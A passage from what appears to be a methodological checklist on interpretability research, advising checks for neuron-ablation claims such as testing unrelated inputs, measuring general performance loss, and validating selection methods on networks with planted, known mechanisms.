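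4. Ablate the same neurons on unrelated inputs. If the answers change there as well, it is wrong to conclude that the set is specific to the original decision. LLaVA's five neurons could pass for dog neurons until someone tried a photograph of a sofa. Yavuz's groups for two-step questions did much better, with far smaller effects on other questions than on their own. Falls in the margin are a fairer comparison here than flips. Closely related inputs are also useful. If the neurons behind "Scar" also matter for the villains of other films, they may help the model name villains in general.

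5. Measure the damage to general performance. If the model can no longer write, it is wrong to conclude that it has lost a particular fact. The tenfold rise in perplexity that Qin and colleagues used to define collapse is much too lenient for this purpose, because a group that raises perplexity by even 20% is doing something for text in general. A fluent wrong answer is better evidence than a string of slashes. When Lu and colleagues zeroed 30 to 150 of the 9,216 neurons in the part of InstructBLIP that passes information from the image to the language model, perplexity stayed between about 4 and 6, but the text no longer matched the picture. That damage is specific to seeing, though not to any one answer. In image classifiers, accuracy on other classes serves the same purpose, and it would expose the 30 filters that reduced Inception-v3 to chance.

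6. Try the selection method on a network with a known mechanism. This guards against trusting a method because its results look sensible. The researcher should first switch the planted mechanism off to confirm that the network uses it, as Liu and Chen did with their planted pathways, and then count how often the method finds it. The method should also run on a similar network without the mechanism, because if it reports the same mechanism there, it is detecting something else. Planted mechanisms may be tidier than the ones that networks learn by themselves, so a method that finds them could still fail on an ordinary model.
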